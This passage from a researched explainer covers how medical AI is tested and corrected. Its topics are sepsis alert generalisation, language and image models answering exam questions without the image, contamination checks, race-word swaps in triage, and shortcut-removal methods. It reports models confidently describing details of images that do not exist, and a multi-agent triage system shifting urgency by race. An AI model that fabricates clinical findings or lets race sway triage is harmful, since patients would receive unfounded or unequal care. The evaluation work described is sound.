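The new version beat the old one everywhere (the old AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84). To check whether alerts come in time to be useful, the researchers counted only scores in the last two rows from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, the usual first signs that someone suspects sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly. The lead times are less conclusive, since they cover only patients the model correctly flagged, and the study did not test whether the alerts changed treatment or saved lives.

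The 60% figure also omits some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model misses all of those cases, it detects about 42% of all cases there.

Precision depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert. The table counts the model as correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay. If a score counts as correct only when sepsis begins within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

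### When a test at another hospital misleads

The four health systems used the same model, but their AUROCs differed by 0.10. Wong and colleagues think differences between the patients explain much of this. Emory and MetroHealth had more people who arrived with sepsis already developing, and sepsis is probably easier to detect in these patients than in those who develop it during a long and complicated stay. Performance also varied with the rate of sepsis across demographic groups, with no clear sign of a separate effect of age, sex or race. A model's score can therefore change at a new hospital because the condition is easier or harder to detect in the patients there, even when the model itself is unchanged.

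A model's threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of cases and would have detected fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests of radiology models but specificity fell by up to 24%. Readers can't see this kind of failure in a paper that reports only the AUROC.

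A model already in use can also affect the results of its own test. The usual definition of sepsis in hospital records requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues considered this possible but found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version came into use. Patients who had sepsis but were never treated for it don't count as cases, so the test cannot show whether the model missed them.

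And the second hospital may share the first one's shortcuts, as both COVID-19 datasets did in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues.

### The best model on average

Developers often assume that the model that scores best on their own data will also score best elsewhere. Average accuracy supports this assumption. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four public collections of X-rays to train 1,800 networks to tell images with any finding from those without. They then tested the networks on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86.

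The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then looked for new images on which the opposite held. They recorded which networks had classified each image correctly, then used an optimisation program to select a fixed number of images on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy at home. To guard against chance patterns, they measured the final correlation on networks not used in the selection. The correlation was −0.60 on a set of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total.

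An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the selected images make up 77% of the total, and model A is right on 70% of them and 95% of the rest, while model B is right on 72% and 75%. B is more accurate on the larger group, but A is more accurate overall (76% to 73%) because its 20-point lead on the remaining images outweighs its 2-point deficit on the selected ones.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT's own account by Jarvis, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. The experiment supports a narrower claim. The networks learned from four collections, not one hospital, and the correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 networks is a tendency with many exceptions. A program also searched for images that would produce this negative correlation, while on randomly chosen images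 the correlation remained strongly positive.

Still, the selected images were not just the difficult ones, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that networks most often got wrong. The selected images also differed from the rest in recognisable ways. For instance, 68% showed less common conditions of the membrane around the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole set. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious correlations. Differences in labelling between the collections could also produce it, because a network that has learned one hospital's labelling habits well will make predictions that differ more consistently from another hospital's labels.

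Few hospitals could repeat this search because it takes hundreds or thousands of networks, and the simpler method of picking the images least like the training data did not find the same failures. A hospital choosing between two products can do a more modest test by running both on data from its own past patients and comparing them within each group on its list, since the product that does worse on average may do better in some groups.

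## Testing medical language models and image-and-text models

A large language model is a network trained to continue text, usually on a vast amount of it, and it can answer questions on almost any subject. Image-and-text models also accept pictures. A hospital cannot run most of the earlier checks on a general model whose developer does not disclose the training data. It cannot tabulate diagnoses by source, search the data for copies of its test cases or retrain the model on a cleaner split. It can still compare patient groups, because that requires only the model's answers.

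The usual evidence for these models is their score on exam questions. MedQA, a standard set, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to 28 model configurations in October 2026, and the best got 96.9% right. However, 108 of the questions may refer to a picture that the models never received. The best configuration made 40 mistakes in total, so it answered at least 68 of those 108 correctly. Nobody reviewed whether the pictures were necessary, and the text may have been enough. But a correct answer can also come from a clue in the options or from a copy of the question in the training data. Testers can investigate by changing the input and checking whether the answer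 changes.

### Removing the image

Leaving out the image is equivalent to blacking out the lungs in an X-ray. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on quiz questions from two medical journals. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. So although GPT-5 originally scored higher on the *JAMA* questions, that score is weaker evidence that it can read images.

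A doctor could often name the likely disease from the description alone, so a model that answers without the image isn't necessarily at fault. The researchers therefore picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the safer response.

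Gu and colleagues tested where the extra correct answers came from by keeping the right answer and replacing the wrong options with options from other questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

This control tests whether GPT-5 legitimately inferred the diagnosis from the description or used a clue in the options. If it had inferred the diagnosis, unrelated wrong options would have made the questions easier, as they did when it had the image. But its accuracy without the image fell to the level of guessing, so the clue lay in the original set of options. Perhaps the right answer had the most in common with the others, or the same list of options was in GPT-5's training data, but the control doesn't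 show which. It also covers only these 175 questions, and on the other NEJM questions GPT-5 may well have made sound inferences from the text.

Shuffling the answer options gave a less certain result. Without the image, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right after the shuffle, while the smaller o4-mini got the same number right as before. A drop as small as GPT-5's may be partly chance. Testing each question in several random orders would show more clearly whether the order of the options affects the score.

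### Whether newer models still do this

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of questions about images and videos. When the researchers removed the pictures without telling the models, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most types of question than when it wasn't told, so tests that include this warning may understate the problem. In a separate test with 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, so a hospital could receive a diagnosis even if its image upload had failed.

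The same study contains a hint of improvement. On 2,000 expert-level medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% with images and 49.2% without them, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77.8% and 37.9%. Scoring higher with images and lower without them is the desired change. However, according to the paper, every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, which is inconsistent with Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 39.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro may also have scored lower without images because it refused to answer more often.

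In September 2026, models that anyone can download could still answer many image-based medical questions without seeing the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of such models on 7,706 questions from six medical collections. Average accuracy was 62.6% with everything provided and 54.0% without the image. The models kept about 86% of their score, much as GPT-5 had on the NEJM questions a year earlier.

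The questions are part of the problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading image-and-text models they compared it with and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that reveal the answers.

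Current models do use images when a task requires them. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from real online consultations in China, the leading models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone and 14 to 20 points higher when they also had the patients' images. In *IMCBench* (2026), which scores conversations about medical images, removing the image made Claude Opus 4.6's answers measurably less safe. The drop in safety for GPT-5.2 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

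One response is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models, which left 240 of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That fall exaggerates the problem, because the filter also deletes good questions that a model guesses correctly. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of good questions. All three models chose wrongly from the text on the questions that remain, so the text probably leads them to a wrong option. This would explain a score below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers advise using the filtered set only to compare the models used to filter it.

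Swapping the image avoids this selection. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the newly correct answer 51.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% on the original questions. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairs of images and answers, though the new images may have been harder to read. Since 51.7% is far above chance, the image clearly influenced many of the answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes two further swaps. An X-ray with the opposite finding should reverse the model's answer, and an unrelated picture should stop it from answering.

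### Replacing the right answer

Text-only questions need a different alteration. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them, and all six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, lost the fewest correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, going from 55 to 29, and the remaining three models lost between 18 and 25.

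Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would have been unaffected. But the new wording could have caused the errors, because even a model that works out the right treatment may pick the nearest alternative if that treatment isn't on the list.

A simple control is to replace a wrong option with the same phrase, leaving the right answer on the list. If accuracy holds, the phrase itself isn't confusing. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on their 175 image questions, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". With the images present, all five models improved, GPT-5 from 66.3% to 71.7%. The odd option did not confuse the models, apparently because they tended not to choose it. The same tendency could explain part of the drop in accuracy that Bedi and colleagues found, because the odd option was the right answer in their questions.

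*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models from 2026 on 2,576 exam questions, with and without the answer options. Without options, the models answered in their own words, and another model judged whether each answer matched the official one. Average accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%, judging by the paper's accuracy and cost figures. Two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 38 and 40 percentage points.

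An expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the 31-point drop. But some exam questions are hard to answer without the list of options, and a medically reasonable answer may differ from the official one. No doctors took the version without options, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to language models.

Wang and colleagues' *MedQA-MM* study used a narrower alteration, which makes the cause of a drop in accuracy easier to identify. In 306 of its questions, the right option was clearly longer or more specific than the rest. The researchers edited wrong options to remove this clue, and average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only caused general confusion, the errors would have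 spread over all the wrong options. The edits may have made some wrong options more medically plausible, although reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled option edits medically valid.

These results cannot show whether the weakness has shrunk since 2025, because each study altered different questions in a different way. However, the reasoning models lost the least accuracy in the test by Bedi and colleagues. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, but gave it only the unaltered questions.

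### Questions the model may have seen before

The popular exam questions are available online, so many models' training data probably includes them. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus matched the original question in 26.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 25.9%, compared with 9.3% for the weakest model. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points when they answered with the options and 14.5 when they answered without them. Even so, most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct.

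This evidence is indirect. A distinctive list of options can reveal the subject to a model that has never seen the question, and questions that are easy to answer may also be easier to reconstruct. A model can also recall an answer without being able to reproduce the whole question.

Questions written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from newly published case reports, and 239 physicians checked the questions. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they dated from before the end of its training data, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they came later. The drop was smaller in *LiveMedBench* (2026), where 32 of 38 models did worse on later cases than on the full set, but none by more than 4 points.

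Later cases may also be harder, or depend on medical advice that was not in the model's training data. A tester can check whether the cases got harder by comparing models whose training ended at different times. If the cases got harder in March, every model's score should fall in March. If memorisation or outdated knowledge explains the drop, each model's score should fall after its own training cut-off. Doctors could then identify the cases that depend on new advice, to separate outdated knowledge from memorisation.

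Keeping some questions secret is another safeguard. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which describes a safety test, published 30% of the test's cases and withheld the rest. To see how access to the answers would affect scores, its developers gave two systems the published cases and answers. Both systems scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the secret ones. A hospital can do the same by writing questions from its own recent cases and never posting them online. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 68.3% on 30 public questions and 72.0% on 112 secret ones. These results give no sign that publishing questions inflated scores, although the test's developers do not consider the comparison a proper test of contamination.

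### One changed word in an emergency case

A tester can also change a detail that should not affect the answer, but such details are hard to find. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), adding emotional language to cases lowered GPT-5's score on the study's own index by 39%, but a patient's distress can be medically relevant.

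Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, took 120 real emergency cases and changed only a demographic word in each, describing the same patient as, for example, "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a language model acted as a team of doctors. Each copy assigned the patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), then revised it over two rounds after reading some of the other copies' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tested five downloadable models in four team layouts, which differed in which answers each copy could read, and ran each combination three times.

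In a layout where every copy read all the others, the Qwen3 model rated the Black version of the patient more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs of decisions and the White version more urgent in 6. The net difference of 17 pairs equals an average of 0.047 urgency levels per pair. The gap was in the same direction in all 20 combinations of model and layout, and ranged from 0.019 to 0.069. The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run even when the text is identical, but random variation would favour both versions about equally.

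Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because each model's average error, measured against the urgency levels that hospital staff had recorded, differed by at most 0.034 levels between the two versions. Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful even though it gives Black patients faster care, because it diverts limited emergency capacity according to race instead of need.

The study provides convincing evidence that discussion within the team did not remove the bias. Its evidence that every model has at least one layout that amplifies the bias is much weaker. The layout cannot affect the copies' first answers, because they have not yet read each other's. Yet the gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across layouts, which can only be chance. Every reported change between first answers and final decisions is smaller than that spread. If discussion widened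 or narrowed the gap at random, a model tested in four layouts would have a 94% chance of at least one widening.

Telling the final step to ignore demographics, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the copies' urgency levels already reflected the bias. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The researchers' preferred remedy gives each copy a different version of the patient. Where all the copies could read each other's answers, this reduced the gap between the copy given a Black patient and the one given a White patient by 67 to 94%. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the team makes one decision for all versions, so the final gap is zero by design. Removing the race word before any copy is given the case also makes the gap zero, at about the same accuracy, but it may fail if other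 details in the record reveal the patient's race.

The cases came from a single emergency department, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the models were far from the strongest of 2026. But the method needs no access to a model's training data or internal workings, so a hospital can repeat it on any product it is considering. The hospital should compare the final decisions of the whole system, and submit some unchanged cases twice to measure how much the answers vary when the case stays the same.

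## Correcting a confirmed fault and reporting it

Once tests confirm that a model relies on a shortcut or learned from the wrong label, the developer has six options and can combine several.

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect better data | A group is missing, or the label measures the wrong thing | Slow and expensive |
| Rebalance the data | Every combination of disease and confounder occurs, even if some are rare | A few patients gain a lot of influence |
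| Retrain with a constraint | The confounder is recorded in the training data | Can remove signs of disease |
| Adjust the outputs | Nobody can retrain the model, but staff know the confounder for each new patient | Does not improve the ranking within a group |
| Narrow the intended use | The model works for patients whom staff can identify | Other patients get no benefit |
| Withdraw the claim | Little performance remains without the shortcut | The work may have to start again |

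Some faults have few possible corrections. The care-management algorithm required a new label because reweighting patients cannot turn the cost of care into a measure of need. The Epic sepsis model is unreliable until a blood count is available, so a hospital could ignore its scores before then.

### Rebalancing the label and the confounder together

Balancing only the diagnosis strengthened the link between hospital and pneumonia in the two-hospital example. To remove the link, the developer has to balance both at once, by giving each patient the weight

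(patients with the same diagnosis × patients at the same hospital) / (all patients × patients who share both).

For a patient with pneumonia at hospital B, the weight is 450 × 1,000 / (2,000 × 50) = 4.5. The developer can multiply that patient's loss by 4.5 or show the model the image 4.5 times as often.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, as collected | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B, as collected | 50 | 950 |
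| Hospital A, reweighted | 225 | 775 |
| Hospital B, reweighted | 225 | 775 |

After weighting, pneumonia has a prevalence of 22.5% at both hospitals, so the metal marker no longer helps to predict it. The predicted risks will be too low at A and too high at B until they are recalibrated for each hospital. The method also relies on the 50 patients with pneumonia at B, each of whom now counts 4.5 times, so anything unusual about them has more influence on the model. If B had no patients with pneumonia, as in many COVID-19 datasets, weighting could not correct the imbalance.

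### Removing the confounder from the embedding

Other methods change the training so that the network's embedding reveals less about the confounder. Adversarial learning uses the same kind of network as shortcut testing, with one output for the disease and another for the confounder, and always applies a negative factor, −λ. The shared layers then learn to minimise

disease loss − λ × confounder loss.

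The larger λ is, the more strongly training pushes those layers to discard the confounder.

A second approach splits the embedding into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and adds a penalty, λ × D(z₁, z₂), for any dependence between them. One choice for D is distance correlation, which measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another is mutual information, estimated with an extra network that learns to tell real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones.

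*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods on three tasks. The first was to separate low from high digits, with thin or thick handwriting as the confounder. The second was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The third was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on eye scans to which the researchers had added an artificial filter effect as the confounder. They selected training images so that 95% followed one pattern, such as men with fluid and women without it. They then tested the networks on images in which 95% broke the pattern.

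| Training method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

These are AUROCs on the reversed test images. Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with distance correlation was the most consistent method. The combination clearly helped with the artificial filter effect. It beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01 for sex, the only natural confounder in a medical task, and that difference is far smaller than the variation between training runs. But it trained quickly, taking about three minutes on the X-rays, compared with two for rebalancing and 52 for mutual information.

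Rebalancing alone left more of the confounder in the embedding than the combination did. A probe correctly identified the patient's sex from the disease part of the embedding 67% of the time after rebalancing alone and 54% after the combination, compared with 50% for guessing. This difference matters less than the AUROCs, because a model can encode sex without using it to predict disease.

The benefit also depended on how strong the pattern was in the training data. For the digits, no method helped much until more than 85% of the images followed the pattern, but at 98% the best methods raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%. The two-hospital example would be at about 71% on this scale. Adversarial learning without rebalancing became less effective on the X-rays above 90%, though it still beat standard training at 95%. This is probably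 because sex and diagnosis then nearly coincide, so the network cannot easily discard information about sex without losing some about diagnosis.

Real datasets usually have several confounders. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger from older people on brain scans, with both sex and the source dataset linked to age. A standard network's accuracy fell from 96% to 27% on test images with both links reversed. Correcting for one confounder at a time raised this to only 46%. Correcting for both raised it to 83% with mutual information and 82% with rebalancing. Rebalancing made the training set more than three times as large. On images where neither confounder was linked to age, rebalancing reached 87% and mutual information 83%. All these methods require the developer to name the confounders in advance.

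### Hospital signatures in tumour images

Developers can also add a correction to a large pretrained network without retraining it. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) froze eleven image networks, most of them pretrained on pathology slides, and trained a small adversarial add-on for each. The task was to tell two types of breast cancer apart in 4,029 image patches from four hospitals. For one network, UNI, the AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for recognising the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the cancer type.

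The data made this apparently good trade-off easy to achieve. The patients were all White women aged 60 to 79, and the researchers kept only patches that another network had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The training and test slides came from the same four hospitals, so these figures are not evidence of better performance at a fifth hospital.

The hospital score may also exaggerate how much information disappeared. For one network, MUSK, the score was exactly 0.5 in every round of cross-validation, which suggests that the hospital classifier had begun to give every patch the same output. A classifier can fail this way while the embedding still contains the information. To check, a developer should freeze the corrected embedding and train a new, preferably flexible, probe on it.

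### When removing the hospital removes the disease

Suppose hospital A is a referral centre for severe pneumonia. Large cloudy areas in the lungs then indicate the hospital as well as the disease, so an adversarial method will push the network to ignore them. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of ways to make scans from different sites comparable, warns that methods that enforce invariance can remove biological signal for this reason.

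Experiments on brain scans show how large the damage can be. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, removed the directions that revealed the scanning site from all five stages of a frozen network, then used the network to outline brain structures. The overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the directions that encoded the site also encoded anatomy. Removing the site directions from only the last stage did no harm. The experiment concerned general anatomy rather than disease severity, but the mechanism is the same.

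The sacrifice may also bring no benefit. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) found that removing the dataset signal from brain MRI networks also removed information about the type of scan, which the networks had to recognise, and did not improve performance on other datasets. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue, found that a gentler correction worked better. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding cut the accuracy of a hospital classifier from 91% to 71%. Stronger corrections cut it to below 60% without improving the main task. Like batch correction, even subtracting an average can remove information about a disease when its prevalence differs between hospitals.

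A developer can test for this loss by measuring the AUROC within each hospital before and after the correction. In the two-hospital example, a good correction lowers the pooled AUROC, because the marker no longer contributes. It should not lower the AUROC within hospital A or hospital B, where the marker never helped. If the AUROC within the hospitals falls, the correction has probably removed signs of disease.

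### Adjusting the outputs for each group

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the embedding alone and treat the shortcut as a calibration problem. If 75% of patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung and 25% of the others do, a well-calibrated model starts from a different risk in each group. The correction moves both groups to a common prevalence, such as 50%:

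adjusted odds = predicted odds × odds at the common prevalence / odds at the group's own prevalence.

A patient with a drain and a predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9. Dividing by 3 gives corrected odds of 3, or a risk of 75%. A patient without a drain and a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, and dividing by 1/3 also gives corrected odds of 3, or 75%. Both patients had equally strong signs of disease, and the gap in their predicted risks came from the drain. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on reweighted validation data.

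They tested a standard network on 100 X-rays. The correction lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where relying on the drain gave the right answer, and raised it from 0.23 to 0.73 where relying on the drain gave the wrong one. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung, even though the drain dominated its predictions. Each AUROC is based on about 50 images, so it could easily be off by 0.07. The correction went too far with MedSigLIP, a frozen pretrained network, which then did better on the images where relying on the drain gave the wrong answer (0.87) than on the others (0.76).

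Both scores compare patients with a drain to patients without one. A calibration curve normally keeps the order of patients within a group, so the method cannot improve the ranking among untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find. The method also requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

Developers who cannot label the shortcut in every image may still be able to assemble a small set of images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher network on such a set. They trained a student network on the large flawed dataset, with an extra loss term that penalised differences between its predictions and the teacher's. The term compared predictions at the final output and, using probes, at several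 earlier layers.

In one test, the researchers added a small square to every training X-ray with a collapsed lung and to none of the others. On X-rays from another institution, a standard network had an AUROC of 0.55 and the student had 0.76, about the same as a network trained without the squares (0.74). On test images with squares in both classes, the student reached 0.75 when it copied the teacher's layers, but only 0.64 when it copied just the final output.

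The teacher was usually trained on 20% of the original data. For skin images, training it on as few as 56 pictures still reduced the bias substantially. But the teacher's data had to be very clean. The student was noticeably worse when the square, always in the same place, appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images. The shortcuts were artificial, and a real one may be harder to keep out of the teacher's data. Developers should also test the teacher by itself, since a small model trained on clean data may already be good enough.

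### Tuning the correction and testing again

Every correction has a strength to tune, such as λ. If the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, any correction that works lowers the validation score, so the developer will choose the weakest setting. Tuning therefore needs validation data in which the shortcut does not predict the disease, or at least enough labelled exceptions to the shortcut to score separately. Boland and colleagues balanced the shortcut in their validation data for most experiments.

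Kina and Petersen instead scored the two kinds of validation image separately and maximised the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs. For scores of 0.995 and 0.23, the ordinary average is 0.61 but the harmonic mean is 0.37, so a high score on one kind does less to offset a low score on the other.

The developer then has to rerun every check, including those the original model passed. In the knee X-ray study, blocking one artefact led the networks to use others. A correction can also worsen calibration or widen a gap between patient groups. The final score must come from patients whose data were not used to find the fault or tune the correction.

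Similar results across hospitals still do not prove that a model has learned biology. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves this for a test of whether a given embedding implies the same risk at every site. Failing this test shows that at least one assumption behind a purely biological explanation is wrong. But a model can pass if differences between sites raise some patients' risks and lower others' by amounts that cancel out.

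### What to report

A reader needs to know what the fault was, how the developer found it, which corrections failed and what the scores were before and after correction. Such details are often missing. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of 705 studies.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Several of its items apply directly to a corrected model.

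| Topic in TRIPOD+AI | What to report after a correction |
| --- | --- |
| Data and participants | Hospitals, dates, reasons for exclusion and treatments received |
| Data preparation | Each processing step, and whether it was the same for all groups |
| Model building | Every correction tried, its settings and the data used to tune it |
| Class imbalance | Why and how the data were rebalanced, and any recalibration afterwards |
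| Fairness | Methods used to reduce gaps between groups, and the reasons for them |
| Performance | Scores with confidence intervals, including key subgroups and differences between hospitals |
| Limitations | Remaining shortcuts and groups too small to test |

Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge whether the study behind a model is sound. It has 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. A complete report can still describe a badly designed study, so reviewers need PROBAST+AI as well as a reporting checklist.

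In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance that advises makers of AI-enabled devices to show that their data represent the intended patients, to keep development and test data independent, and to report performance by subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form. Retraining a device already on the market may require a new FDA review, unless the agency has approved a plan for that change in advance.

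The EU AI Act goes further and legally requires makers of high-risk systems to check for bias. These systems include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Makers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they cannot detect or correct a bias without it. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.
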